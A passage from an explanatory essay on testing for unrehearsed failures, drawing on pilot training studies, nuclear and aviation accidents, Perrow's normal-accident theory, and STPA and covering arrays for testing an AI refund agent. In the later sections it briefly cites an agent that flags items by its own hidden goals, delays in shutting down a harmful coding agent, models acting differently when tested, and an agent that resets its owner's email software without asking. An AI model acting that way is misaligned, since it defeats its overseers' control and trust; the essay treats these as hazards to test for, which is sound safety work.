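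Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tried to teach some of it with a procedure called COOL:

1. Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
3. Outline: decide what makes sense, what doesn't, and what the problem might be.
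4. Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned the procedure, and another twelve practised handling the same faults without it. Both groups had a briefing on startle and surprise. Each pilot then flew a light aircraft alone through four scenarios. In the first, one wing flap failed to extend. In the second, cargo slid towards the tail during take-off and forced the nose up. In the third, a bird strike set off a false stall warning, and in the fourth, the airspeed indicator was wrong.

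The researchers scored each pilot against a list of criteria:

| Share of criteria met, on average | Without COOL | With COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a sudden roll | 78% | 55% |
| Diagnosis of the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions, such as leaving more room for the landing | 34% | 60% |

The procedure improved the pilots' later decisions but worsened their immediate flying, and both differences were statistically significant. The cargo scenario shows how the two can conflict. The researchers had told the pilots that urgent flying always came before COOL. But among the COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far, five of the eight with voice recordings began reading out their instruments before they had brought the nose back down.

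Landman and colleagues think the experiment itself may have encouraged this. The pilots knew its purpose was to test the procedure, so they may have been unusually keen to use it. The researchers suggest simplifying COOL and adding "Fly" as a first step.

Equal numbers of pilots in the two groups identified each fault, so better diagnosis doesn't explain the better decisions. Nobody worked out that the cargo had moved. Most blamed the elevator, the control surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, or its trim. But a pilot who knows only that the nose tends to rise can still climb higher before extending the flaps, or land without them. The researchers had deliberately chosen criteria for decisions that would be sensible even if the pilot never found the cause. Such decisions are especially useful in a new situation, where the right diagnosis may not occur to anyone.

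The larger study by NLR is weaker evidence. In it, 44 volunteer pilots from KLM took a 90-minute class and had about an hour of simulator coaching in a similar technique. Pilots using it relax and check on their colleague, then say what they see and hear, and only then interpret it and decide what to do.

Nineteen pilots flew a test scenario before any training and another at the end. Instructors recorded whether each pilot called out observations before interpreting them. Eight did so before the training and 16 afterwards. The number who checked on their colleague rose from four to 13. Self-control hardly changed, with 17 pilots staying calm in the first scenario and 15 in the last.

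The study had no untrained group for comparison. The first scenario was an electrical failure that blanked some of the screens, and the last was a lightning strike that froze a control panel. Some of the change could reflect the different scenarios or an extra hour in the simulator. The instructors were also scoring whether pilots did what the course had just told them to do, which doesn't show that the pilots handled the emergency better. Even by that measure, fewer pilots used the course's breathing technique at the end of the coaching than at the start.

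Immediately after the course, 28 of the 44 pilots said they would use the technique in future. Two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine of them had since experienced a startling or surprising event, but only one had used the technique to control their emotions during it. Seven reported using it in other circumstances and finding it calming. The numbers are small, and the pilots who replied may have been the more enthusiastic ones, but the results still give a reason to doubt that a single session changes how pilots respond to a real surprise.

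### Reactor crews and incomplete procedures

Pilots often have only seconds to respond. Reactor crews usually have longer, and they have written procedures for what to check and do at each step of an emergency. If the procedures covered everything, a crew could follow them without working out for itself what was wrong.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, examined whether crews need to do more than that. They ran variants of two emergencies in the training simulators of two nuclear plants. In one, reactor coolant leaked from the high-pressure system into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat from the reactor. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, and the researchers filmed and analysed 38 runs.

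The crews followed the procedures, but in a number of cases they had to go beyond them to handle part of the emergency. Roth and colleagues describe two kinds of reasoning this required. Situation assessment means building an explanation of the plant's condition and looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict it. Response planning means checking whether the next step in the procedure will achieve its purpose in the actual circumstances, and adding what the procedure lacks if it won't.

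A crew may need both when there is a leak. The first alarms can resemble those of a leak elsewhere, so a crew that only answers the procedure's questions may spend its time in the wrong part of the plant. A crew that asks why one reading doesn't fit may find the source sooner. The pilots with the shifted cargo could choose a safe way to land without knowing the cause, but operators can't close off a leak until they know where it is.

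The researchers chose events that the written instructions didn't fully fit, so this evidence covers new kinds of situations as well as unexpected ones. It doesn't show how the crews learned to reason this way, because all of them were trained operators and the researchers didn't compare crews that had practised differently. They might have learned it from simulator sessions, from years of running the plant, or from studying how the plant works.

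Mumaw, Swatzier and colleagues (1994), in *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, argue for training these skills directly. Operator training had traditionally concentrated on formal procedures, but in a severe accident the procedures may be less detailed or may not exist. That is a good reason to think procedural drills aren't enough. Testing whether direct training of these skills works would take an experiment like the Dutch one on varied practice, with some crews learning to diagnose unfamiliar faults and others repeating standard drills.

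### How new a simulated event can be

People tested in a simulator expect something to go wrong. NLR considers it almost impossible to produce the startle and surprise of a real flight there, and one of its pilots complained that the scenarios weren't frightening enough to make him need the technique. In the 2017 stall experiment, researchers surprised the pilots by giving them a false account of what would happen next, a method that can't be used many times on the same people. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

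These experiments probably understate how much surprise impairs people in real emergencies, because a pilot in a simulator isn't afraid of dying and hasn't learned from years of uneventful flights to expect another one. But the researchers often made the task harder by putting airline pilots in an unfamiliar light aircraft, having them fly without a colleague, or asking them to look away at the critical moment. The experiments don't show how far these opposing effects cancel out, so the percentages don't carry over directly to airline flights.

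How well training appears to work also depends on the test event. After varied practice, nine of ten pilots landed with two faults that followed the principles they had practised, but the same pilots showed no clear advantage when the airspeed indicator failed. Both tests were surprises, and a researcher who ran only one could have reached a very different conclusion about varied practice. A result about "unexpected events" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the test event differed from the training.

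Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so even the least familiar of these events was new only to the people who faced it. Researchers can use such events to compare ways of training, but not to estimate how often crews would cope with an emergency that no designer had foreseen. The only evidence on that comes from real accidents.

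## Trained crews in emergencies they had never practised

After an accident, investigators can compare what a crew had practised with what it faced. They can't rerun the accident with a crew that had trained differently, so any claim that other training would have helped is partly a judgement. They also seldom write long reports about emergencies that crews resolve without damage. But their reports do cover conditions that no simulator session had included.

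### Practised responses that misled

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to release excess pressure, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

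Emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water, but the operators turned them down from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the right water level in the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam steadies the pressure of the cooling water. If the tank fills completely, the cushion disappears and the pressure becomes hard to control. The reactor was losing water through the open valve at the top of the tank, and some of what remained was boiling. But the level in the tank was rising, so the operators thought there was too much water in the system.

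Much of the reactor's core was left without water and was severely damaged. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. Their response would have protected an overfilled system, but this one was leaking, and the response removed its main protection.

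The Kemeny Commission thought the operators' training might have been adequate for normal operation, but called it greatly deficient for serious accidents. Regulators had focused more on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, than on slow leaks. Newsletter writer Jack Devanney cites another inquiry's finding that the training simulator stopped if the system filled with water. Operators could therefore practise avoiding that condition, but not managing it.

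Nobody had rehearsed this accident, but people had foreseen it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only 9% power and somebody closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the mistake did little harm. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that the same mistake could lead to a very serious accident in other circumstances, but nobody sent the operators new instructions.

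Thirty years later, on 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots raised the nose, and the Airbus A330 climbed to 38,000 feet and stalled. The pilots never recovered from the stall, which requires lowering the nose, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds without a break (Occupational Health & Safety, *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells*, 2011). The chief investigator said the two co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012).

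The Flight Safety Foundation reports that BEA, the French accident investigator, found that all three pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings at low altitude, in a known scenario. They had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists among the causes. Near the ground, a steep climb at full power is a reasonable first response. At 35,000 feet, the engines have little power to spare and the aircraft is much closer to a stall. The low-altitude drill may have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose, but nobody can establish that from the recordings.

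The BEA recommended that simulators reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully and that training scenarios include the effects of surprise. The experiments on surprised pilots support using surprise in training to expose weaknesses, but they don't show how much the practice would help in a different emergency.

### Lost instruments at Fukushima Daiichi

The crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 had instruments but misread the situation. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut power to most of the instruments at Units 1 and 2. Operators worked by torchlight, and staff took batteries from cars to restore some of the gauges. In its training for severe accidents, the company that ran the plant had assumed that control-room instruments would work.

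Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that runs without pumps as long as its valves are open. It started automatically after the earthquake. Operators then stopped and restarted it several times to keep the reactor from cooling faster than procedure allowed, and it happened to be off when the tsunami arrived. As the power failed, the control system closed some of the condenser's valves. The operators could no longer see whether the condenser was working, and managers in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that it was. Japan's government-appointed investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had ever operated the condenser in a real event.

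That evening, one of the repaired gauges showed water above the top of Unit 1's fuel, although later analysis indicated that the fuel was already exposed and melting. The gauge compared the reactor's water with a separate column of water, and extreme heat had made its reading wrong.

Staff eventually pumped water into the reactors with fire engines. This was sensible improvisation, but it was delayed because the emergency manuals didn't cover it and nobody was clearly responsible for it. Practice with the condenser would probably have helped the operators recognise sooner that it had stopped. It would not have restored power or kept out the floodwater, so a lack of training alone doesn't explain the accident.

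### Recoveries that nobody had fully rehearsed

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in cruise. Fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. A United vice president told reporters that the crew had no training for a total hydraulic failure because the airline considered it "extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*. A total failure would have been extremely unlikely if the three systems could fail only independently, but the broken engine was a common cause of all three failures.

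The pilots found that they could steer roughly by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of power. Dennis Fitch, a training instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles while the others flew, talked to controllers and prepared to land. He had rehearsed part of the problem on his own initiative. After learning of a Japanese airliner that lost its hydraulics in 1985, he had wondered whether anyone could fly with throttles alone and tried something similar in a simulator.

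The aircraft reached Sioux City, Iowa, about 44 minutes after the engine failed, and crashed as it landed. *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a summary by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, reports 111 deaths among the 296 people on board. Investigators later had pilots try to land a simulated DC-10 with the same damage. They concluded that airlines could not train crews for such a landing because the outcome depended on too many things outside a pilot's control.

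The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had far less time. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of their Airbus A320 soon after take-off from New York. Airlines practised double engine failures, but typically from cruising altitude, where a crew has many minutes to restart an engine. This aircraft reached only about 3,060 feet. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes how the captain took the controls and the first officer began the checklist. They soon realised that they were flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart and were too low to gain speed by diving.

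The captain had already started a small generator in the tail, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist. The generator kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight computers running. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, and all 155 people on board survived.

NTSB (2010) concluded that training for a double failure at low altitude would make pilots practise critical thinking, decision-making and "task shedding" (dropping less urgent work). It also thought that training on the visual illusions of landing on water would have better prepared the crew to land on the river. It therefore asked the FAA to require both kinds of training. The double-failure scenario was specific, but it was meant to teach skills that crews could use in other emergencies.

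In both recoveries, the crew kept control of the aircraft first and divided the remaining work. Airlines teach this as crew resource management, which covers how people share tasks, information and decisions. Albright's *Case Study United Airlines 232* credits United's decade of investment in this training. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* lists the crew's decisions and teamwork among the reasons people survived the landing in the Hudson.

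It's hard to say how much the training helped. Airlines widely teach crew resource management, so many crews that fail have also learned it. The NTSB wrote that the Hudson landing succeeded mostly because of "a series of fortuitous circumstances", including calm water, good visibility and nearby boats. The aircraft also carried rafts that weren't required for the flight.

The successful crews also knew what they had lost, an advantage that had little to do with teamwork. Two silent engines or dead controls were hard to misdiagnose, even though nobody had trained the crews to cope with them. For some time, the crew at Three Mile Island had working pumps and the crew of Flight 447 had working flight controls that they could have used to recover, but neither crew understood that it needed to. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that reactor crews sometimes have to work out the plant's condition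 for themselves. Five accidents can't prove the pattern, but they suggest that an unfamiliar emergency is more dangerous when it looks like a familiar one.

### The simulator tests of the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing used simulators to judge whether pilots could handle a fault in it. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the reading stayed high after the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

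Boeing's engineers recognised that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. To see how pilots would respond, they made a simulator's stabiliser move at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the engineers wanted to test the response to this movement regardless of its cause, so they didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off warnings.

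| What the pilots would notice | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| The wheel linked to the stabiliser turns | Yes | Yes |
| The control column becomes harder to hold | Yes | Yes |
| The nose moves down | Yes | Yes |
| The control column shakes to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| An alert reports that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| An alert reports that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

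The last three rows describe a different task. Pilots in the simulator had one problem, and every sign indicated the stabiliser, whereas pilots with a faulty sensor had several possible problems and a checklist for more than one of them. The shaking control column even suggested that the nose was too high, while MCAS was pushing it down.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and, if it continued, follow a procedure they knew from memory. That procedure included using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Based on these assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance, Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second mildest of four categories. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots evaluate the change in a simulator, and kept the rating. According to the Indonesian accident report,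 which AirInsight quotes, a "major" rating didn't require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

Three crews then encountered the fault on real flights. On the first, a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018, the captain used the switches to cut the power after the stabiliser had moved several times. He turned the power back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew landed safely with help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The captain reported some of the alerts but not the shaking column, and that omission made the fault harder for maintenance staff to find.

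The same aircraft crashed on its next flight, killing all 189 people on board. Its crew had countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes. The FAA then revised the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor and to tell pilots who used the cut-off switches to leave them off. Four months later, in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that power to the stabiliser came back on shortly before MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

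The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots, and recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a fault. The NTSB was assessing Boeing's assumptions, and it left the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

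Boeing's testers simulated the dangerous movement but not the fault that caused it, so they missed the other conditions that would accompany it. The shop's testers could make the same mistake by deleting a confirmation from the refund agent's inbox while every other service runs normally. In a real outage, the fault that loses the confirmation might also delay the ledger.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

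The sociologist Charles Perrow, who began from Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better tests and training can't prevent every such accident. He described two properties of a system:

- Its interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see.
- Its parts are tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop or substitute something.

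Perrow thought a system that was both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, would eventually have an accident in which several small failures combined faster than anyone could understand them. He called this a "normal" accident because it follows from the system's structure, not because it happens often. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely causes another to fail. It's easy to follow how the parts of a dam affect one another, even though they are tightly coupled.

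Extra safeguards may not solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact. MCAS is a good example, because Boeing added it to make the aircraft easier to handle, and one bad sensor made it counteract the pilots. Perrow also thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control so that everyone acts quickly and in the right order. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

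Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations do. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. Officers give the orders in routine operations, but when the pace rises, people defer to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on the deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work, and report mistakes without expecting punishment.

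Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because whenever a complex system hasn't had an accident, he can say that not enough time has passed. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. By the rule of three, ten years without a serious accident show only that the rate is below about one every three years. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls behind an apparently excellent record that he sided mostly with Perrow.

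Three Mile Island gives some support to both. The Kemeny Commission called an accident like it "eventually inevitable", which sounds like Perrow's view, but its reasons were faults in training, procedures, control-room design and learning from earlier incidents, all of which people could have corrected. A crew that knew about Davis-Besse might well have left the pumps on. Perrow would reply that organisations rarely know which of their many warnings matters until afterwards. Similarly, the 737 MAX flight to Jakarta was a clear warning that went largely unreported.

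For testers, the disagreement is about whether a thorough search could ever cover the dangerous combinations. Perrow's argument is a reason to simplify a system or slow down its chain of effects rather than rely on tests to find every path. The Berkeley research is a reason to ask who can notice a problem and stop the system. Testers can do both without predicting the particular accident.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

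A crew learns from failing in a simulator, but an AI system that fails an evaluation stays the same unless its developer changes it. Developers can train a model on the cases it failed, but those cases are then no longer a fair test. If they train it on one version of the double refund, they have to test it on other versions to find out whether it learned a principle or only that case.

It's also harder to know what an AI system has rehearsed. An airline keeps records of each pilot's training, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include accident reports, other companies' procedures and discussions of the very fault being tested. The model may have learned about a condition that the testers think is new, so a good result doesn't necessarily mean that it would cope with one that is new to it.

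Copies of one model share its flaws, while human crews differ more. Suppose an unrehearsed fault appears at 1,000 sites at once. If each site has its own crew, and each crew independently has an even chance of coping, almost certainly between 450 and 550 sites will fail. If every site uses the same model, and there is an even chance that this model can't cope at all, either every site will fail or none will. The expected number of failures is 500 in both cases, but only the second carries a large risk that every site fails at once.

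Crews with the same manuals and simulators share blind spots, as copies of a model do, which is shown by the repeated mistake at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Copies of a model can still act differently because their answers are partly random and their circumstances vary. A developer can also correct every copy it controls within hours, whereas the warning about Davis-Besse had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island after 13 months.

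Developers can rerun a model thousands of times in the same scenario, which no airline could do with pilots. If 20 crews all handle a fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If a model handles it in 3,000 independent runs, that limit falls to 0.1%. But extra runs don't reveal how the model would handle conditions the scenario leaves out. Boeing could have put 3,000 crews through its simulator test without showing any of them a shaking control column and disagreeing instruments. This lesson applies to AI better than most of the findings about crews do, because it concerns test design and doesn't depend on human stress or memory.

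Pilots and models may both behave differently when they know they are in a test. In simulator tests for the Flight 1549 investigation, pilots who knew what was coming tried to return to an airport. Some succeeded by turning at once, but one crashed after waiting 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened. Knowing about the test helps a pilot by removing the surprise, but it may lead a model to behave more cautiously than it would in real use. Researchers can at least give a model the same surprise repeatedly, because it normally starts each run with no memory of the last.

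The recoveries also don't show that a system that improvises is safer. Pilots who steer with their engines and an agent that resets its owner's email software are both trying to work around a missing tool. The DC-10 crew had no better option and understood what was at stake, but the email agent could have stopped and asked its owner. A test that rewarded only finishing the task would have scored the agent's solution as a success.

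## How to design test coverage

Boeing's engineers designed their simulator test around the stabiliser's movement and left out the warnings that would accompany it. Testers are less likely to make that mistake if they start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to its possible causes. They then turn those causes into test conditions and combine them within a limited number of runs. The numbers below assume a limit of 10,000 runs for the shop's refund agent.

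### Work backwards from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this. It treats safety as a matter of control, so an accident can happen because something gave a harmful command, or failed to give a necessary one, while every part was working. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
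2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, list the ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. She counts damage to a business as a loss, along with injury and death. The shop might list three losses: paying money it doesn't owe, failing to pay money it does owe, and losing the ability to take card payments. One hazard is that the agent can still send refunds when the ledger doesn't match the actual payments.

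The shop's testers originally thought only about bad refunds, so they missed the emails about banks. If they start from the loss of card payments, they have to ask which of the agent's commands could cause it, including the command to send email. They may still need someone who has worked in card payments to see how an email could cause that loss.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows each of them for one of the agent's commands and one that its supervisors can give.

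| How the command is unsafe | The agent sends a refund | Staff pause all refunds |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | A customer never gets money the shop owes | Refunds continue while the ledger is wrong |
| It does harm when given | The customer already has the money | Customers wait although nothing is wrong |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ledger hasn't caught up yet | The agent has already paid hundreds of people twice |
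| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because a refund is a single command | Staff lift the pause before the ledger catches up |

To find causes, analysts examine what the controller, meaning the person or program giving the command, believed about the state of the system. Thomas (2018) calls these beliefs the process model, which the controller forms from feedback and other information. The refund agent paid twice because a late ledger gave it a wrong process model. The operators at Three Mile Island also had a wrong process model, because an indicator light showed only that a valve had received a signal. An AI system can also have an accurate process model but the wrong aim. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an agent that appears to flag conversations as expected but chooses them according to its own goals.

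Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. One of the unsafe commands they identify is an order to shut down a copy of the agent, given only after that copy has done harm. The order could come late because the company's decision procedure is slow or because the warning sits in a queue. They point to a 30-minute monitoring delay as a possible weakness. An agent taking one action per second would take 1,800 actions in that time. A test of the model alone wouldn't reveal these delays, so testers have to time the whole chain from the harmful action to the shutdown.

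Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, and they haven't confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. This finding is a good reason to use STPA, but it doesn't show what share of real failures an analyst would foresee.

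Carlucci and colleagues expect different people to draw different control structures and find different hazards, so the shop should have two groups do the analysis separately and combine their lists. It can also ask a language model for more candidates, as Carlucci and colleagues did, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. Both groups should watch how staff actually work. The manual may say that staff check every case the agent hands over, when in practice they approve most after reading the agent's summary.

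The developers also belong in the control structure because they can change the agent's instructions or replace the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA for this purpose, using it to identify sources of harm during development as well as use.

### Turn causes into test conditions

Each cause suggests a condition to vary in a test. Testers can begin with four values for each condition: normal, slow or partial, missing, and misleading.

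| Condition | Normal | Slow or partial | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Pays and confirms | Pays after an hour | Rejects every instruction | Pays, but the confirmation goes missing |
| Ledger | Up to date | Running late | Offline | Shows another customer's refunds |
| Order record | Complete | Lacks some items | Blank | Has the wrong price |
| Staff | Reply in minutes | Reply in hours | Never reply | Approve everything |
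| Customer | Waits for an answer | Writes again in the same case | Never replies | Opens a second case with no link to the first |
| Other agents | Send correct messages | Send them late | Send nothing | Send false instructions |
| Agent's instructions | Clear and current | Don't cover this case | Fail to load | Contradict one another |
| Email | Arrives | Arrives late | Bounces | Goes to the wrong person |

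Many tests of agents cover only normal conditions. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for tool use assume tools respond correctly and on time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six other agent benchmarks and finds that five inject no faults and one does so partially.

Agents notice a tool failure most easily when the tool returns an error message. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice because the agent has to compare it with something else. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* therefore injects three kinds of fault: wrong content, bad timing, and data in the wrong structure. It concludes that larger models aren't necessarily more tolerant of these faults, so developers shouldn't assume that upgrading the model will fix this kind of weakness.

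Messages between agents need the same kind of testing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that testers have to create many communication faults because these are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The shop's testers might delay a message from a fraud-checking agent until after the refund has gone out, or deliver it twice.

Tests should also vary how the supervisor behaves. Testers should find out what the agent eventually does if it asks for approval and nobody answers. They should also try a supervisor who approves everything, because a safeguard that relies on a person can fail in that way while appearing to work.

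A shared outage changes several conditions at once. To test a data centre failure, testers should shut down the simulated data centre and let the consequences follow, because setting each condition by hand can leave out an effect they didn't know about. They also need to simulate many cases at the same time so that a queue can build up for the staff.

### Cover combinations and their order

Eight conditions with four values each make 4^8, or 65,536, full combinations. That is too many to test in 10,000 runs, but testers can cover every combination of values within small groups of conditions with far fewer tests. They use a covering array, a table in which each row is one test. In a pairwise array, every pair of values from any two conditions appears in at least one row.

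Here is a small array for three conditions that are each either present or absent. There are eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Confirmation goes missing | Ledger runs late | Staff are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. But no test has all three faults, so this array can't reveal the double refund, which needs all three. It also has no test with exactly one fault, so if test 4 fails, the testers have to run more tests to find out whether both of its faults were necessary.

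The full list of eight conditions has 28 pairs of conditions, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 448. One test contains 28 of these. In theory 16 tests could cover them all, but some pairs inevitably repeat. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, published a table of the smallest known arrays and the proven lower limits:

| Every combination of | Number of combinations | Fewest tests that can cover them |
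|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 448 | Between 19 and 22 |
| 3 values | 3,584 | Between 76 and 88 |
| 4 values | 17,920 | Between 304 and 508 |
| 5 values | 57,344 | Between 1,028 and 2,044 |
| 6 values | 114,688 | Between 4,112 and 7,225 |
| All 8 values | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The higher figure in each range is the size of an existing array, so 22 tests are enough to cover all the pairs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) reports that seven conditions with four values each need 21 tests, so eight need at least that many. Testers rarely have to build an array themselves. NIST (2008), the American standards institute, offers ready-made arrays for download, although the statistician Ulrike Grömping notes that some are substantially larger than the best known.

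A pairwise array misses most larger combinations. The 22 tests can contain at most 34% of three-value combinations and 9% of four-value combinations. The double refund requires four conditions together: a lost confirmation, a late ledger, slow staff and a customer who opens a second case. *Higher Strength Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, an experiment on five Unix programs, found that arrays covering larger combinations exposed more faults. It also found that ordering the tests to cover small combinations first was no worse at exposing faults early. Testers can therefore start with pairs and continue to threes and fours as their budget allows.

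An array can cover fewer combinations in practice than it lists. If the agent's instructions fail to load, it may never look at the ledger, so the run doesn't test how the agent handles a late ledger. Testers should record which conditions the agent encountered and count only those. They should also identify impossible combinations before they build the array. Suppose the ledger runs on the payment service's computers, so one can't be offline while the other works. If testers delete a test with that combination, they may lose up to 27 other pairs it was meant to cover.

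Even an array of all 65,536 combinations wouldn't specify the order of events. Eight events can happen in 40,320 orders. Testers can cover both orders of every pair of events with only two tests, by running any sequence and then its reverse. But the double refund depends on the order of four events. The payment service has to recover first, then the customer has to write again, and then the ledger has to catch up and the staff reply, in either order. Only two of the 24 possible orders fit, so a random sequence and its reverse have only a one-in-six chance of including one of them.

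When testers suspect a dangerous combination, they can keep the conditions fixed and shuffle the events. Fifty random sequences would have about a 99% chance of including at least one that leads to the double refund. Testers should also vary the time between events, because a ledger that is twenty minutes late does no harm if the customer waits an hour.

### Divide the runs

No formula gives the right way to divide 10,000 runs. The split below would suit the first release of the refund agent, whose mistakes cost money but can't injure anyone.

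| Type of test | Runs | What the shop learns if it sees no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cases | 3,000 | The failure rate in ordinary cases is probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Adversarial search | 3,000 | These searches didn't find a failure, which gives no failure rate |
| Random combinations | 2,500 | The agent got through nearly every combination of four values at least once |
| Scenarios from an independent team | 1,500 | The agent can cope with most conditions that its developers didn't prepare it for |

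Representative cases come from real use, perhaps as replays of last month's cases. They are the only runs that give a failure rate for ordinary use. Using all 10,000 runs on them would lower the limit on that rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,300, which is a modest gain. But if one case in 1,000 occurs during an outage, those runs would include only about ten outage cases, and probably none with the whole chain of events behind the double refund.

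Adversarial search gets the same number of runs because it can find failures that random tests would almost never hit. The testers could run ten searches of 300 runs, each aimed at a different unsafe command from the STPA table. Separate searches are less likely than one long one to keep returning to a single weakness. When a search finds a failure, the testers should use some of its runs to repeat the failure, so that the developers know how often it happens.

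For the random combinations, a program picks a value for each of the eight conditions and shuffles the events. With only 22 runs, a covering array would be much better than random choice. With 2,500, random choice should produce each combination of four values about ten times and miss only about one of the 17,920. The repeats are useful because an agent can handle the same situation correctly once and wrongly the next time. The double refund also needs the right order of events, so these runs have about a 56% chance of staging it. Another 508 runs on a four-way array wouldn't add much, but a search aimed at double refunds would.

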